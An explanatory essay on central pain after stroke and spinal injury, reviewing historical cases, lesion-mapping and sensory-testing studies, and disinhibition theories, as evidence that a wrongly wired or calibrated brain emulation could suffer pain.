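# Central pain syndromes as evidence that neural defects can generate pain

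## Central pain and the pathway it arises in

Central pain is pain caused by damage or dysfunction in the brain or spinal cord, although the person feels it in a part of the body that has no injury. In 1891, the German neurologist Ludwig Edinger reported one of the first recognized cases, a 48-year-old woman he called "Frau R". Canavero and Bonicalzi quote his report at length in *Central Pain Syndrome*. A bleed deep in Frau R's brain had left her right arm and leg weak, and violent pain in both limbs began at once. Lukewarm water felt very hot on those limbs, and cold water hurt intolerably. Getting dressed made her cry. Very high doses of morphine barely helped, and in 1888 she took her own life because of the pain. The autopsy showed damage in the thalamus, a relay station for sensation in the middle of the brain, on the side opposite the painful limbs.

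Most authorities of the time did not believe that pain could start in the brain, and they usually attributed such cases to nerves in the limb or to muscle spasm. Edinger answered that Frau R's involuntary movements could not have caused her pain, because the pain began straight after the stroke, months before the movements did. He also saw none of the changes in the limbs' blood vessels that another doctor, Greiff, had suggested in 1883 as the cause of pain in a similar patient, a 74-year-old woman who had tearing pains in her left arm after several strokes.

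The condition got its best-known name on 7 June 1906, fifteen years after Edinger's paper, when the French neurologists Jules Dejerine and Gustave Roussy presented the "thalamic syndrome" to the Société de Neurologie de Paris. Their patients had a slight weakness on one side that soon improved, a lasting loss of feeling on that side, some clumsiness, and trouble recognizing objects by touch. Most also had severe, persistent pain on the weak side that no painkiller relieved. Guédon, Thiebaut and colleagues (2019), in *Dejerine-Roussy syndrome*, matched the lesions of two of the original patients to a modern atlas of the thalamus. In both, the damage included the nucleus that relays sensation from the body and the front part of the neighbouring pulvinar. Yet one of the two, "Hud", had no pain, so damage in roughly this area was not enough to cause it.

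These patients are relevant to brain emulation, the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal workings. If a fault in the brain can cause pain when nothing is wrong with the body, then an emulation with wrongly wired or calibrated pain-processing regions might also be in pain, without any injury or anyone intending it. How well the clinical evidence supports this inference depends on what exactly goes wrong in the patients.

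### Pain, nociception and the kinds of pain

Nociception is the process by which nerves detect and transmit signals about actual or threatened tissue damage. It can happen without pain. *Pain Terms* (2011), the field's standard vocabulary from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), lists raised blood pressure and reflex withdrawal of a limb as consequences of nociception that can occur without any sensation of pain.

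*The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". The phrase about resemblance replaced the 1979 wording, "described in terms of such damage", which critics said seemed to require speech and so would exclude newborns and most animals. The new wording easily fits central pain. Frau R's arm was in no danger, but what she felt resembled what people feel when an arm is being hurt. The notes add that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone, and that a person's report of pain deserves respect.

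The philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, whom the task force consulted, had complained that the old definition conflated what pain is with how others can detect it. They proposed defining pain as a conscious experience similar in important respects to the one that tissue damage typically causes. The distinction matters for computer models, because even an emulation that exactly reproduced a brain's nociceptive activity would be in pain only if it had experiences. The IASP notes allow for pain in humans and animals that cannot communicate, but they do not mention machines.

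Researchers sort pain by its mechanism. Nociceptive pain, such as that of a broken wrist, comes from actual or threatened damage to tissue other than nerves, in someone whose sensory nervous system is working normally. Neuropathic pain comes from a lesion or disease of the somatosensory nervous system, the part that carries information about the body. A doctor needs evidence of the lesion or disease to use this term, because symptoms such as pain on light touch do not establish it. IASP adopted a third term, nociplastic pain, for patients who fit neither description. *Dolor nociplástico* (Häuser and Kosek, 2026) defines it as pain from altered nociception that nociceptive and neuropathic mechanisms do not fully explain. A common example is fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain. A patient can have more than one of these kinds of pain at once.

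Central pain is neuropathic pain caused by a lesion in the brain or spinal cord. Central post-stroke pain follows a stroke anywhere along the pain and temperature pathway, and is called thalamic pain when the stroke is in the thalamus. Doctors long used "thalamic pain" for every kind of central pain, but Canavero and Bonicalzi want to end this usage because most patients' lesions are outside the thalamus. A spinal cord injury can also cause central pain, which people typically feel in parts of the body that have lost some or all of their normal sensation.

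Central sensitization is a process rather than a diagnosis. Neurons in the spinal cord or brain that normally respond to noxious stimuli begin responding more strongly to their usual input, or to input that was previously too weak to activate them. Thalamic pain, central post-stroke pain and the central pain of spinal cord injury all involve a lesion by definition, but central sensitization does not require one and can contribute to any kind of pain. Häuser and Kosek warn specifically against treating it as another name for nociplastic pain.

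IASP defines "central pain" as pain from a primary lesion *or dysfunction* in the central nervous system. Its newer entry for "central neuropathic pain", the stricter sense that neurologists now use, requires a lesion or disease. A brain with every connection in place and some synapses set too strong would fit the older definition, but not obviously the newer one. This matters for emulations because the conditions that best show a brain defect causing pain involve lesions, while many of the errors one would worry about in an emulation do not.

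### From the skin to the cortex

When someone touches a hot pan, nociceptors in the skin respond first. These sensory neurons have a high threshold, so they fire in response to intense heat, pressure or chemical irritation but not ordinary warmth or pressure. They send electrical signals to the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter. There, a dense network of short local excitatory and inhibitory neurons processes the signals, and the balance between excitation and inhibition affects what is sent to the brain. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (Van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) describes how inflammation or nerve injury can upset this balance by weakening inhibition, strengthening synapses, or letting touch signals enter the pain pathway.

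The spinothalamic tract carries pain and temperature signals from the dorsal horn to the thalamus. Most of its fibres cross to the other side of the spinal cord near where they start, which is why pain caused by a stroke on one side of the brain is usually felt on the other side of the body. The classic target is the ventral posterior thalamus, which has one nucleus for the body and another for the face, but anatomists still disagree about where the fibres end. A group led by A. D. Craig traced spinothalamic fibres in primates to a separate nucleus devoted to them, but others doubt that this nucleus exists. Lemos, Barbosa and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions of neuroimaging in central poststroke pain*, report that brain imaging has not convincingly shown it.

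For the last stretch, from thalamus to cortex, the best evidence is a tracing experiment in primates by Dum and colleagues. They infected dorsal horn neurons belonging to the spinothalamic system with a herpes virus that jumps from each neuron to the next one along the route, and then looked for the neurons it had reached in the cortex. Lemos and colleagues give the resulting estimates of where spinothalamic output ends up:

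| Cortical area | Approximate share of spinothalamic output |
|---|---|
| Posterior insula | 40% |
| Medial parietal operculum | 30% |
| Mid-cingulate cortex | 25% |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | 5% |

The posterior insula and the parietal operculum adjoin each other, in and above the deep fold at the side of the brain. Together they receive about 70% of the pathway's input to the cortex, with about 40% going to the posterior insula alone. The primary somatosensory cortex, which receives most other information about the body, gets very little. This pattern agrees with imaging studies of central post-stroke pain, which repeatedly find strokes in the posterior insula and operculum. The percentages describe anatomy in healthy animals and do not measure how much each area contributes to the way pain feels.

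The spinothalamic tract is one of several pathways from the spinal cord to the brain. Other tracts run to the brainstem, and one of them reaches the parabrachial complex, a cluster of neurons that acts as a general alarm and connects directly to the amygdala, which is involved in fear. In mice, one route bypasses the thalamus. *A direct spino-cortical circuit bypassing the thalamus modulates nociception* describes an experiment in which researchers put a fluorescent virus into the sensory neurons of the lower back and found spinal neurons that connect directly to the sensorimotor cortex. Humans may or may not have a similar circuit. Van Strien and Hollmann conclude that no brain region deals exclusively with pain, and note that people can often still feel pain after large lesions. Because there are several parallel routes, a stroke in the thalamus can interrupt one and leave others intact.

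Signals also travel down from the brain to the spinal cord. The periaqueductal gray, in the midbrain, receives input from the cortex and the amygdala and sends its output mainly to the rostral ventromedial medulla, in the lower brainstem, which in turn acts on the dorsal horn. Some neurons in this part of the medulla, called ON cells, boost nociceptive signals, and others, called OFF cells, damp them. The locus coeruleus, a small nucleus that produces noradrenaline, can also reduce pain through a descending pathway, although in chronic pain it may increase it. Opioids and the placebo effect both work partly through these descending pathways. The brain therefore adjusts the strength of the nociceptive signals it receives, and a fault in that adjustment could increase pain without any change in the signals from the skin.

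### Lost sensation and added pain in the same skin

Neurologists divide these patients' signs into negative and positive. Negative signs are losses of sensation, such as being unable to feel a light touch or tell that a metal rod is cold, or barely noticing a pinprick. Positive signs are added sensations, and include allodynia and hyperalgesia. Allodynia is pain from a stimulus that normally does not hurt, such as a sleeve brushing the arm. Hyperalgesia is more pain than normal from something that does hurt. Many patients also have spontaneous pain, which occurs without a stimulus, and they describe it in words such as "burning", "freezing", "electric" and "stabbing".

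In central pain, sensory loss and pain occur in the same patch of skin. Lemos and colleagues describe patients who can't feel pinprick or cold normally and who have pain in the same areas where sensation is missing or disturbed. Hyperpathia combines loss and pain in one response. The threshold is raised, so a weak stimulus isn't felt, but a stronger or repeated one sets off explosive pain that may arrive late, spread, and outlast the stimulus. IASP uses the term anesthesia dolorosa for pain in an area that has no feeling.

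The positive signs of central pain are puzzling. If the spinothalamic pathway simply carried pain signals, cutting it should leave the person with less pain, which would explain only the negative signs. In 1969 Cassinari and Pagni reviewed central pain that followed operations, whose lesions are much cleaner than those of a stroke, and concluded that the essential damage was to the pathway that conveys pain. In some of those operations, surgeons had cut the pathway on purpose to relieve pain, and the new pain was sometimes worse than the old. Canavero and Bonicalzi add that it was practically impossible to foresee which patients this would happen to.

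Early researchers explained central pain in two ways. Edinger thought that injured tissue touching the sensory fibres was producing the pain, and Dejerine and Roussy similarly wrote of the destruction and *irritation* of fibres ending in the lower part of the thalamus. In 1933 Hoffman reported a tiny lesion exactly where spinothalamic fibres end, and suggested instead that the pain-conducting system had changed how it worked and was generating the pain itself. If irritation were the whole explanation, central pain would be weak evidence about what a faulty emulation might undergo, because an emulation has no scar tissue pressing on its fibres unless somebody models it. Central pain would be stronger evidence if it came from a change in how the circuit functions, because an emulation copies the circuit's workings.

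### Emulation, miswiring and miscalibration

"Emulation" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday computing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not produce them in the same way. An emulation matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

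A program that produced Frau R's complaints on cue would be a simulation of her. An emulation would complain because its model thalamus was driving its model cortex the way her thalamus drove her cortex. Only for that reason could a finding about mechanism in patients carry over to a machine. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate question, so a model can meet their minimum requirements for an emulation and still match the original brain badly. They set consciousness aside.

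An inaccurate emulation can be miswired or miscalibrated. Miswiring is a wrong or missing connection between neurons. In miscalibration, the connections are correct but a parameter, such as a strength or a threshold, has the wrong value. In a model of the dorsal horn, losing the connection from an inhibitory neuron would be miswiring, and keeping it at a tenth of its correct strength would be miscalibration. Either error would let more signals through to the brain.

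The two kinds of error tend to come from different stages of the work, which has barely begun for human brains. To map the wiring, researchers slice a preserved brain, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Tracing mistakes become wrong or missing connections in the resulting map, called a connectome, unless a proofreader catches them. The images also contain very little information about receptors, ion channels and transmitters, which determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Researchers have to fit those values to recordings of brain activity, or infer them from structure where no recordings exist. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that inference from structure leaves many of those values unconstrained.

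Stroke most resembles miswiring, though only partly, because it destroys neurons along with their connections. Central sensitization changes how neurons that are still connected respond, so it is closest to miscalibration. Frau R's pain began immediately, but Lemos and colleagues say pain usually begins three to six months after a stroke, and they take the delay as a sign that the surviving circuits reorganize in the meantime. An emulation missing the same connections might also need to reproduce that reorganization before it could develop anything like central pain.

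## Which brain lesions cause pain, and how often

Most people who survive a stroke never develop central pain. Researchers in Denmark sent a questionnaire to all 964 patients in a stroke database for Aarhus County covering the year to February 2005, then examined the 51 surviving patients whose answers suggested possible central pain. At least 7.3% of this population had definite or probable central post-stroke pain, or 8.6% if similar sensations that were unpleasant but not painful were included. The 2021 review *Central Post-Stroke Pain* reports a similar result from a 1995 study by Andersen and colleagues, which followed 207 patients after their strokes and found that 8% had symptoms consistent with central pain within a year.

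Central pain is more common among people whose stroke affected sensation. Lemos and colleagues report rates of up to 18% in stroke patients with sensory deficits, compared with up to 12% in all stroke patients. *Chronic sensory stroke with and without central pain* (Krause, Asseyer and colleagues, 2016) gives a rate of about 20% for strokes whose symptoms are purely or mainly sensory. *Somatosensory Profile of Central Post Stroke Pain of Thalamic Origin* (Berati, Enz and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of 25% to 33% for strokes in the thalamus. In a series of 63 patients with strokes in the lateral medulla, the outer part of the lowest section of the brainstem, 25% developed central pain.

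The thalamic figure is uncertain. In *Assessing the risk of central post-stroke pain of thalamic origin*, Sprenger, Seifert and colleagues (2012) cite two of the same papers as Berati and colleagues but give a rate of about 7% for strokes confined to the thalamus. They also describe a trial in which Lampl and colleagues tried to prevent central pain with the antidepressant amitriptyline. All 39 patients had strokes in the ventral posterior thalamus, and 7 (18%) developed the pain. Even if the true rate is 33%, two thirds of thalamic strokes don't cause central pain.

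For stroke in general, published estimates of how many survivors develop central pain range from 1% to 35%. Some of this variation is due to chance. Bashir, Abdullahi and colleagues (2017), in *Central Poststroke Pain*, found central pain in only 6 of 120 stroke survivors (5%) in Kano, Nigeria. *Post-stroke pain syndromes in Africa* (2026) compares this with 8% in Zimbabwe and 35.4% in a small Egyptian group, but draws no conclusions from the differences because the studies were small and used different methods. Estimates also depend on timing, since researchers who examine people soon after a stroke miss pain that starts later.

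Researchers also have to separate central pain from stroke patients' many other pains, such as those from a stiff shoulder or a spastic muscle. In the Danish survey *Pain Following Stroke*, 39.0% of 608 stroke patients reported new chronic pain, but so did 28.9% of a reference group. A loose definition could therefore make central pain seem several times more common than it is.

*Prevalence and Clinical Patterns of Central Post-stroke Pain Syndrome* (Gulati, Sara and colleagues, 2026), a hospital study from Hyderabad, reports a prevalence of 13.9%, or 100 of the 720 patients screened. But those 720 include 595 patients who were excluded from the study, for reasons that included bleeding strokes, more severe strokes and earlier chronic pain. Of the 125 eligible patients, 100 had central pain. That is 80%, more than ten times the Danish rate, so probably either people in pain were much more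 likely to end up in the study or the doctors diagnosed central pain too readily. Neither percentage is a usable estimate, but the scans are more informative. They showed that 79 of the 100 patients had strokes outside the thalamus, most often in the territory of the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the side of the brain.

### The medulla and the thalamus

The lateral medulla is the first common site of pain-causing lesions above the spinal cord. Pain and temperature fibres from the body cross over in the spinal cord and then ascend through the lateral medulla. Those from the face descend through it on their own side before they cross. When a stroke here causes central pain, the pain is usually severe and felt around the eye and on the cheek on the same side as the stroke. Sometimes it also affects the opposite arm and leg.

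Lemos and colleagues think the pain arises partly because this stroke spares some fibres. Patients with the pain had normal sensation on the other side of the face, so the facial fibres that had already crossed into the medial medulla were probably intact. The reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem, lies next to those fibres. It receives heavy spinothalamic input and passes it on diffusely to the thalamus. On this account, pain follows when a stroke cuts the main tract but leaves this second route working. The argument is indirect, because nobody tested the neighbouring fibres and their state is inferred from facial sensation.

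In the thalamus, strokes that lead to pain lie very close to those that don't, and researchers have used lesion mapping to tell them apart. They outline the damaged tissue on each patient's MRI scan, then digitally stretch each brain to fit a standard template, so that each coordinate marks the same place in every brain. They divide the template into small cubes called voxels and, for each voxel, count how many patients with pain and how many without it have damage there.

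Sprenger and colleagues compared 10 patients who had thalamic pain with 10 who had thalamic strokes but no pain, matched for sex and side of stroke. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds of damage at a voxel among the patients with pain divided by the odds among those without:

$$OR = \frac{V_P\,(N_C - V_C)}{(N_P - V_P)\,V_C}$$

Here $N_P$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of patients with and without pain, and $V_P$ and $V_C$ are the numbers in each group with damage at that voxel. The peak was at the border between the ventral posterior nucleus and the pulvinar, where the lesions of nine of the ten patients with pain overlapped in a volume of about 3 cubic millimetres. No pain-free patient had damage there. This zero count would make the formula divide by zero, so Sprenger and colleagues replaced it with a one, which gives (9 × 9) / (1 × 1) = 81.

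The odds ratio of 81 depends heavily on each patient. If eight of the patients with pain had had damage there instead of nine, the ratio would have been 36. It is also the highest value from a search across the whole thalamus, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. The patients with pain also had much larger lesions (a median of 953.5 cubic millimetres against 205.5), and a larger lesion is more likely to cover any given spot. Sprenger and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the ratio. They still think location matters more than size, partly because one patient with a fairly small lesion had unmistakable thalamic pain.

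Damage to the ventral posterior nucleus as a whole was nearly as common in the patients without pain (eight of ten) as in those with pain (nine of ten), which gives an odds ratio of 2.25.

Krause, Brunecker and colleagues (2012), in *Thalamic sensory strokes with and without pain*, made a stricter comparison among 30 patients who all had lasting sensory symptoms on the side opposite a thalamic stroke. Eighteen of them also had central pain. In both groups, strokes had damaged the ventral posterolateral nucleus, the part of the ventral posterior thalamus that serves the body. The damage in patients with pain was further back, lower and more to the side than in those without pain, where spinothalamic fibres end. This roughly agrees with the location that Sprenger and colleagues found.

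The same patients also provided a test of A. D. Craig's proposal that spinothalamic fibres have a dedicated thalamic nucleus. If losing that nucleus were decisive, most patients with pain should have had damage to it, but Krause and colleagues found partial damage in only three. Three others had pain although their lesions missed both nuclei and mainly affected the front of the pulvinar. Sprenger and colleagues could not settle the question because the standard atlases they used omit Craig's nucleus.

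Lesion mapping has limits that larger samples would only partly remove. Strokes follow the branching of arteries, so they tend to damage neighbouring structures together, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. A damaged voxel may have contained the cell bodies of a relay nucleus or just fibres passing through. The shape of the thalamus also varies between people, which makes it hard to locate a critical spot only a few millimetres across. Finally, these scans show where tissue has died but not the activity of the surviving neurons, some of which must be producing the pain.

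### White matter and the cortex

Strokes can also cause central pain by damaging the white matter that carries fibres from the thalamus to the cortex. Lemos and colleagues locate this damage in the rear limb of the internal capsule, a thick band of fibres beside the thalamus, and especially in its rearmost part. Sprenger and colleagues found a maximum odds ratio of only 5.2 just outside the thalamus, but their study recruited patients with thalamic strokes, so it was poorly suited to judging the white matter. In Hyderabad, 13 of the 100 patients with central pain had strokes in the capsule or in the fibres that fan out above it. A stroke confined to this white matter can disconnect the thalamic relay from the cortex without directly destroying either.

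The posterior insula and the parietal operculum are at the top of the pathway. Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2010) described pain after strokes in these areas as a distinct syndrome, which they called operculo-insular pain. Patients lose normal pain and temperature sensation on the opposite side of the body but keep the senses that travel by the lemniscal pathway, such as fine touch and limb position. Thalamic strokes usually impair both kinds of sensation, but the cortical cases indicate that central pain can arise without any loss of lemniscal sensation.

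According to Garcia-Larrea's 2012 review, *The posterior insular-opercular region and the search of a primary cortex for pain*, the spinothalamic input to this area carries signals about temperature, some kinds of touch and the internal organs as well as pain. It would therefore be wrong to call the area the brain's pain centre. Patients can also have severe pain after a stroke has damaged it, so either the part that remains or other regions must be able to sustain the pain. One candidate is the anterior cingulate cortex, which is consistently active in people who are in pain, but Lemos and colleagues see too little evidence that strokes there cause central pain.

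### Are these sites parts of one network?

Strokes in four different places can produce the same condition, and the places may matter because of what they connect. In *Neuroanatomy and lesion networks of central poststroke pain*, Karoam, Bruss and colleagues (2025) tested this in 72 patients with central pain and 123 stroke patients without it. They used one set of patients to find patterns and another to check them. Before comparing the groups, they marked out the nociceptive pathway from the brainstem to the cortex, including its white matter. Lesions in patients with pain overlapped this pathway more than those in patients without pain did. Ordinary lesion mapping then linked pain to a region that covered part of the sensory thalamus and the white matter beside it, and lay mostly inside the pathway.

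Their third analysis was lesion network mapping, which uses scans of healthy people to work out what a damaged area is normally connected to. Stegemann, Rios and colleagues (2026) describe a common version of the method in *Neuroimaging Correlates of Post‐Stroke Pain After Ischemic Stroke*. They placed each patient's lesion on resting scans of 1,000 healthy brains and measured how closely activity inside the lesion's outline rose and fell with activity in the rest of the brain. Averaging the results over the 1,000 brains gave a connectivity map for each lesion, and they could then compare the maps of patients with and without pain. Researchers call the dataset of healthy scans a connectome, but it records correlated activity between regions, not individual neurons or synapses.

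Karoam and colleagues found that the lesions associated with pain disrupt the hubs and tracts of the nociceptive pathway. The lesions were also connected to patches of the primary motor cortex that lie between the areas for particular body parts and belong to a network for planning and coordinating action. The second finding was new, and its meaning is unclear. Both findings are based on estimates of what a typical healthy brain would lose if it had the patient's lesion, not on measurements of the patient's own brain connections or how they have changed since the stroke.

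In 391 patients with minor strokes, Stegemann and colleagues used ordinary lesion mapping and found no site significantly associated with new severe pain a year later. Network mapping did find an associated network, which included the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. This is weak evidence that networks matter more than exact locations, because only 18 of the patients had new severe pain, and the researchers counted pain of every kind. If only a few of those 18 had central pain and the rest had sore shoulders or headaches, ordinary mapping would be very unlikely to find the lesion site responsible for the central pain. Karoam and colleagues provide better evidence about central pain because they selected patients who had it.

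### What the patients can and cannot feel

Sensory tests can be used to check the scans, because damage to the pain and temperature pathway should change how heat, cold and pinprick feel. In the Danish survey, 57% of the patients with central pain found pinprick abnormally painful, and 40% felt pain from mild cold. *Pathological features of post-stroke pain* (Igawa, Osumi and colleagues, 2025) reported tests on 70 stroke patients at several Japanese institutions, including people with other kinds of pain after stroke. The researchers applied a temperature-controlled device to the skin for three seconds at a time, and used brushes, cotton and a stiff filament.

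| Response on the affected side | Central pain (24 patients) | Other pain (26) | No pain (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain from cold at 8°C | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| Pain from cold at 22°C | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Weakened feeling of cold at 8°C | 50% | 12% | 15% |
| Weakened feeling of heat at 45°C | 67% | 23% | 20% |
| Weakened feeling of touch | 75% | 39% | 15% |
| Pain from light brushing | 38% | 0% | 0% |

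In a statistical model that combined several measures, the odds ratio for central pain was 19.6 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 141.8) for reduced feeling of cold at 8°C and 13.6 (1.13 to 163.12) for cold hyperalgesia. These intervals are so wide that the associations could be modest or very large. Patients who found the device painful rated their pain, and the others rated how cold it felt, so the half who felt 8°C weakly and the half who found it painful were probably different people.

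This evidence is also partly circular, because Igawa and colleagues used sensory signs to decide who had central pain and kept people with tingling or similar sensations out of the pain-free group. Their results may help a doctor tell central pain from pain caused by a shoulder problem, but they are weaker evidence about what causes central pain.

The comparison by Berati and colleagues is better for that purpose because every stroke patient in it had a lesion in the thalamus. They tested 16 stroke patients with central pain, 14 stroke patients without pain and 12 healthy volunteers. The two stroke groups did not differ on any measure of temperature sensation. Both were worse than the healthy volunteers at noticing alternating changes of warm and cold, so this deficit seems to come with the stroke whether or not pain follows.

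The differences between the stroke groups were in touch and pinprick. Patients with central pain needed more force to feel a filament on the hand than pain-free patients did (9.9 millinewtons on average, against 5.2), but pinprick began to hurt them at about half the force (41.8 against 84.7). Healthy volunteers averaged 48.9 for pinprick, so the patients with pain were close to normal on this test, while the pain-free patients needed unusually high force before pinprick hurt. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance after Berati and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, and the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference in temperature sensation.

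### Why the pain often starts late

Most patients notice central pain within six months of the stroke, but researchers have reported onset as late as ten years afterward. Three of the six patients in Kano had it within three months. Of the ten patients with thalamic pain whom Sprenger and colleagues studied, three had pain from the time of the stroke, and the other seven developed it between 15 days and 36 months later. Late onset complicates comparisons with pain-free patients, because they may still develop pain. Sprenger and colleagues required their controls to have been pain-free for at least two years, but one of their patients took three years to develop pain.

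Lemos and colleagues attribute the delay to plasticity, the reorganization of surviving circuits, and there is evidence that such changes happen. In a Japanese experiment they describe, researchers damaged the ventral posterolateral nucleus in monkeys and later found that grey matter had shrunk in the insula and somatosensory cortex, well away from the lesion. Scans of 45 stroke patients showed similar shrinkage in the 23 who had pain, along with losses in frontal areas involved in the emotional side of pain. The human study doesn't show whether the shrinkage helped cause the pain or resulted from living with it. The delay might also have more ordinary causes, such as patients largely ignoring an odd burning feeling while they relearn to walk.

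When pain starts with the stroke, as it did for Edinger's patient Frau R, months of slow rewiring cannot have started it, although rewiring might help to keep it going. A faster change must be responsible, and a sudden loss of inhibition is an obvious possibility. However, the evidence for immediate onset is thin, because only three patients in a group of ten had it. Some of the ten had also had their strokes years earlier (up to 16), so the researchers probably relied partly on memory or old records. It seems that a lesion can sometimes produce pain by itself almost at once, but that in most patients something further has to happen in the surviving circuits.

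Damage to the pain and temperature pathway is therefore typical of central post-stroke pain but not sufficient for it. The link between the two is partly a matter of definition, because doctors diagnose central pain only when the stroke could plausibly explain where it hurts. The evidence that damage is not sufficient doesn't have this weakness. Eight of the ten pain-free patients whom Sprenger and colleagues scanned had lesions in the ventral posterior nucleus, and all 12 pain-free patients in the study by Krause and colleagues had lasting sensory symptoms from a thalamic stroke. A difference of a few millimetres in the lesion may explain why some of these patients had no pain, but nobody yet knows what protected the others.

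## Lost inhibition and abnormal firing in the thalamus

In 1911 the British neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed that pain after a thalamic stroke comes from surviving neurons that the dead ones used to inhibit. They were following the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson's principle that a lesion can cause a positive symptom such as pain only indirectly, by removing whatever was suppressing it.

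Head and Holmes studied patients with thalamic pain, who had trouble judging pain and temperature on the affected side. They inferred that the damaged lateral thalamus normally handles those judgements. But some stimuli distressed the patients far more than they would distress a healthy person. Head and Holmes attributed this distress to the medial thalamus, which the strokes had spared. They thought the lateral thalamus normally inhibits the medial thalamus, so a lateral lesion leaves the medial thalamus overactive.

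The details of Head and Holmes's hypothesis have not held up well. Craig (1998), in *A New Version of the Thalamic Disinhibition Hypothesis of Central Pain*, points out that very few fibres run directly from the lateral to the medial thalamus. Head and Holmes also never explained why a lesion would remove the inhibition but leave the excitation, when they apparently thought both came from pain signals in the lateral thalamus. Craig does cite a clinical survey that agrees with their main idea. Thalamic lesions caused central pain only if they included the rear of the lateral thalamus, and lesions confined to the medial thalamus never caused it. One would expect this if the medial thalamus has to survive to produce the pain, but also if central pain simply requires damage to the spinothalamic pathway, so the survey does little to show which explanation is right.

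### How losing neurons can raise activity

A small calculation shows how a circuit with fewer working parts can become more active. Take a group of neurons that excite one another and also drive inhibitory neurons, which inhibit the group in return. Let $r$ be the group's average firing rate, $b$ its input from outside, $w_E$ the strength of the excitation it feeds back to itself, and $w_I$ the strength of the inhibition that comes back. When the rate is steady, it equals the sum of these influences:

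$$r = b + w_E r - w_I r \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{b}{1 - w_E + w_I}$$

Set $b = 1$ and $w_E = 1.2$, and weaken only the inhibition:

| Strength of inhibition ($w_I$) | Steady firing rate ($r$) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | none exists |

Each further cut has a larger effect than the last because the denominator is approaching zero, which it reaches at 0.2. Feedback then returns everything the group has just produced, the outside input adds to it, and the rate climbs until something outside the model stops it, such as a neuron's maximum firing rate.

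A stroke that removes inhibition usually removes some input as well. If it halves $b$ to 0.5 and lowers $w_I$ from 0.7 to 0.3, the firing rate rises to 5, two and a half times what it was before the stroke, even though the group receives less input.

This toy model has one group of neurons, instantaneous inhibition and invented numbers, and it produces a firing rate, not pain. It shows only that the idea of release is coherent and that the firing rate can rise without any neurons dying. Killing inhibitory neurons lowers $w_I$, but so does weakening their synapses or letting chloride build up inside the cells they inhibit.

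### Cold signals and the thermal grill

Craig also explained central pain as a release from inhibition, but he proposed that the inhibition comes from cold signals in the lateral pathway, which normally suppress pain signals in a medial pathway.

Craig's account starts with two kinds of neuron in lamina I, the outermost layer of the dorsal horn. COLD cells respond to cooling from about 34°C, close to normal skin temperature. HPC cells (for "heat, pinch, cold") respond to painful heat and pinching, and also to cooling below about 24°C. Both kinds are active at 20°C, yet a surface at that temperature feels cool and doesn't burn. Craig proposes that HPC signals travel through the medial thalamus to the anterior cingulate cortex, while COLD signals travel through the lateral thalamus to the insula and, there or somewhere beyond, reduce the effect of the HPC signals. Below about 15°C, HPC cells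 become more active than COLD cells, and cold starts to hurt.

A stroke that cuts the cold route would remove this restraint while HPC signals kept arriving. The patient would barely sense cold but would feel mild cooling as burning. This fits the icy, burning quality of many patients' pain and explains how a patch of skin can be both numb to cold and painful when cooled. It also explains why lesions at so many levels have similar effects, since a lesion anywhere between the spinal cord and the insula could interrupt the same cold signals. Head and Holmes had noticed that more than two thirds of their patients with thalamic pain felt better when they went into a warm room.

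Researchers can also block cold signals in healthy people by applying sustained pressure to a nerve. The pressure blocks insulated fibres, including the ones that signal cold, before it blocks the thin uninsulated C fibres, many of which signal pain. Mild cooling then stops feeling cold and begins to burn, at temperatures as high as 24°C instead of the usual 15°C. This is causal evidence that losing one signal can make a harmless stimulus painful, although the loss here is in a nerve, not the brain.

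The thermal grill gives a similar result without blocking anything. The Swedish physiologist Thunberg first described it in 1896. A person lays a hand on a row of alternating cool and warm bars, at about 20°C and 40°C. Neither temperature hurts by itself, but together they cause a burning, icy pain.

Craig and Catherine Bushnell recorded how lamina I cells respond to the grill. The warm bars halved the activity of COLD cells but left the response of HPC cells to the cool bars unchanged, which shifted the balance towards the HPC cells, as painful cold does. Craig and Bushnell subtracted the average COLD activity from the average HPC activity, and the difference correctly predicted that people would rate the grill as about as painful as a uniform surface at 10°C. In a brain imaging study, cool or warm bars alone activated the insula and somatosensory areas. The full grill also activated part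 of the anterior cingulate cortex, and its activation pattern did not differ statistically from that of painful cold. This correlation does not show that the cingulate activity produces the burning.

A rival theory, which *A Review on Various Topics on the Thermal Grill Illusion* calls the addition theory, explains the grill without any release from inhibition. It proposes that warm and cold signals add up in a shared pathway, and that the total is strong enough to hurt. Green and colleagues found that the grill feels about as intense as the warm and cool sensations added together, which supports this theory. Both theories predict that the grill will feel burning, so the illusion alone can't show which is right. Researchers also disagree about where the signals interact. *Ineffectiveness of tactile gating shows cortical basis of nociceptive signaling* takes the failure of touch to suppress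 the illusion as a sign that they interact in the cortex, which would fit Craig's account better than it would fit a purely spinal explanation.

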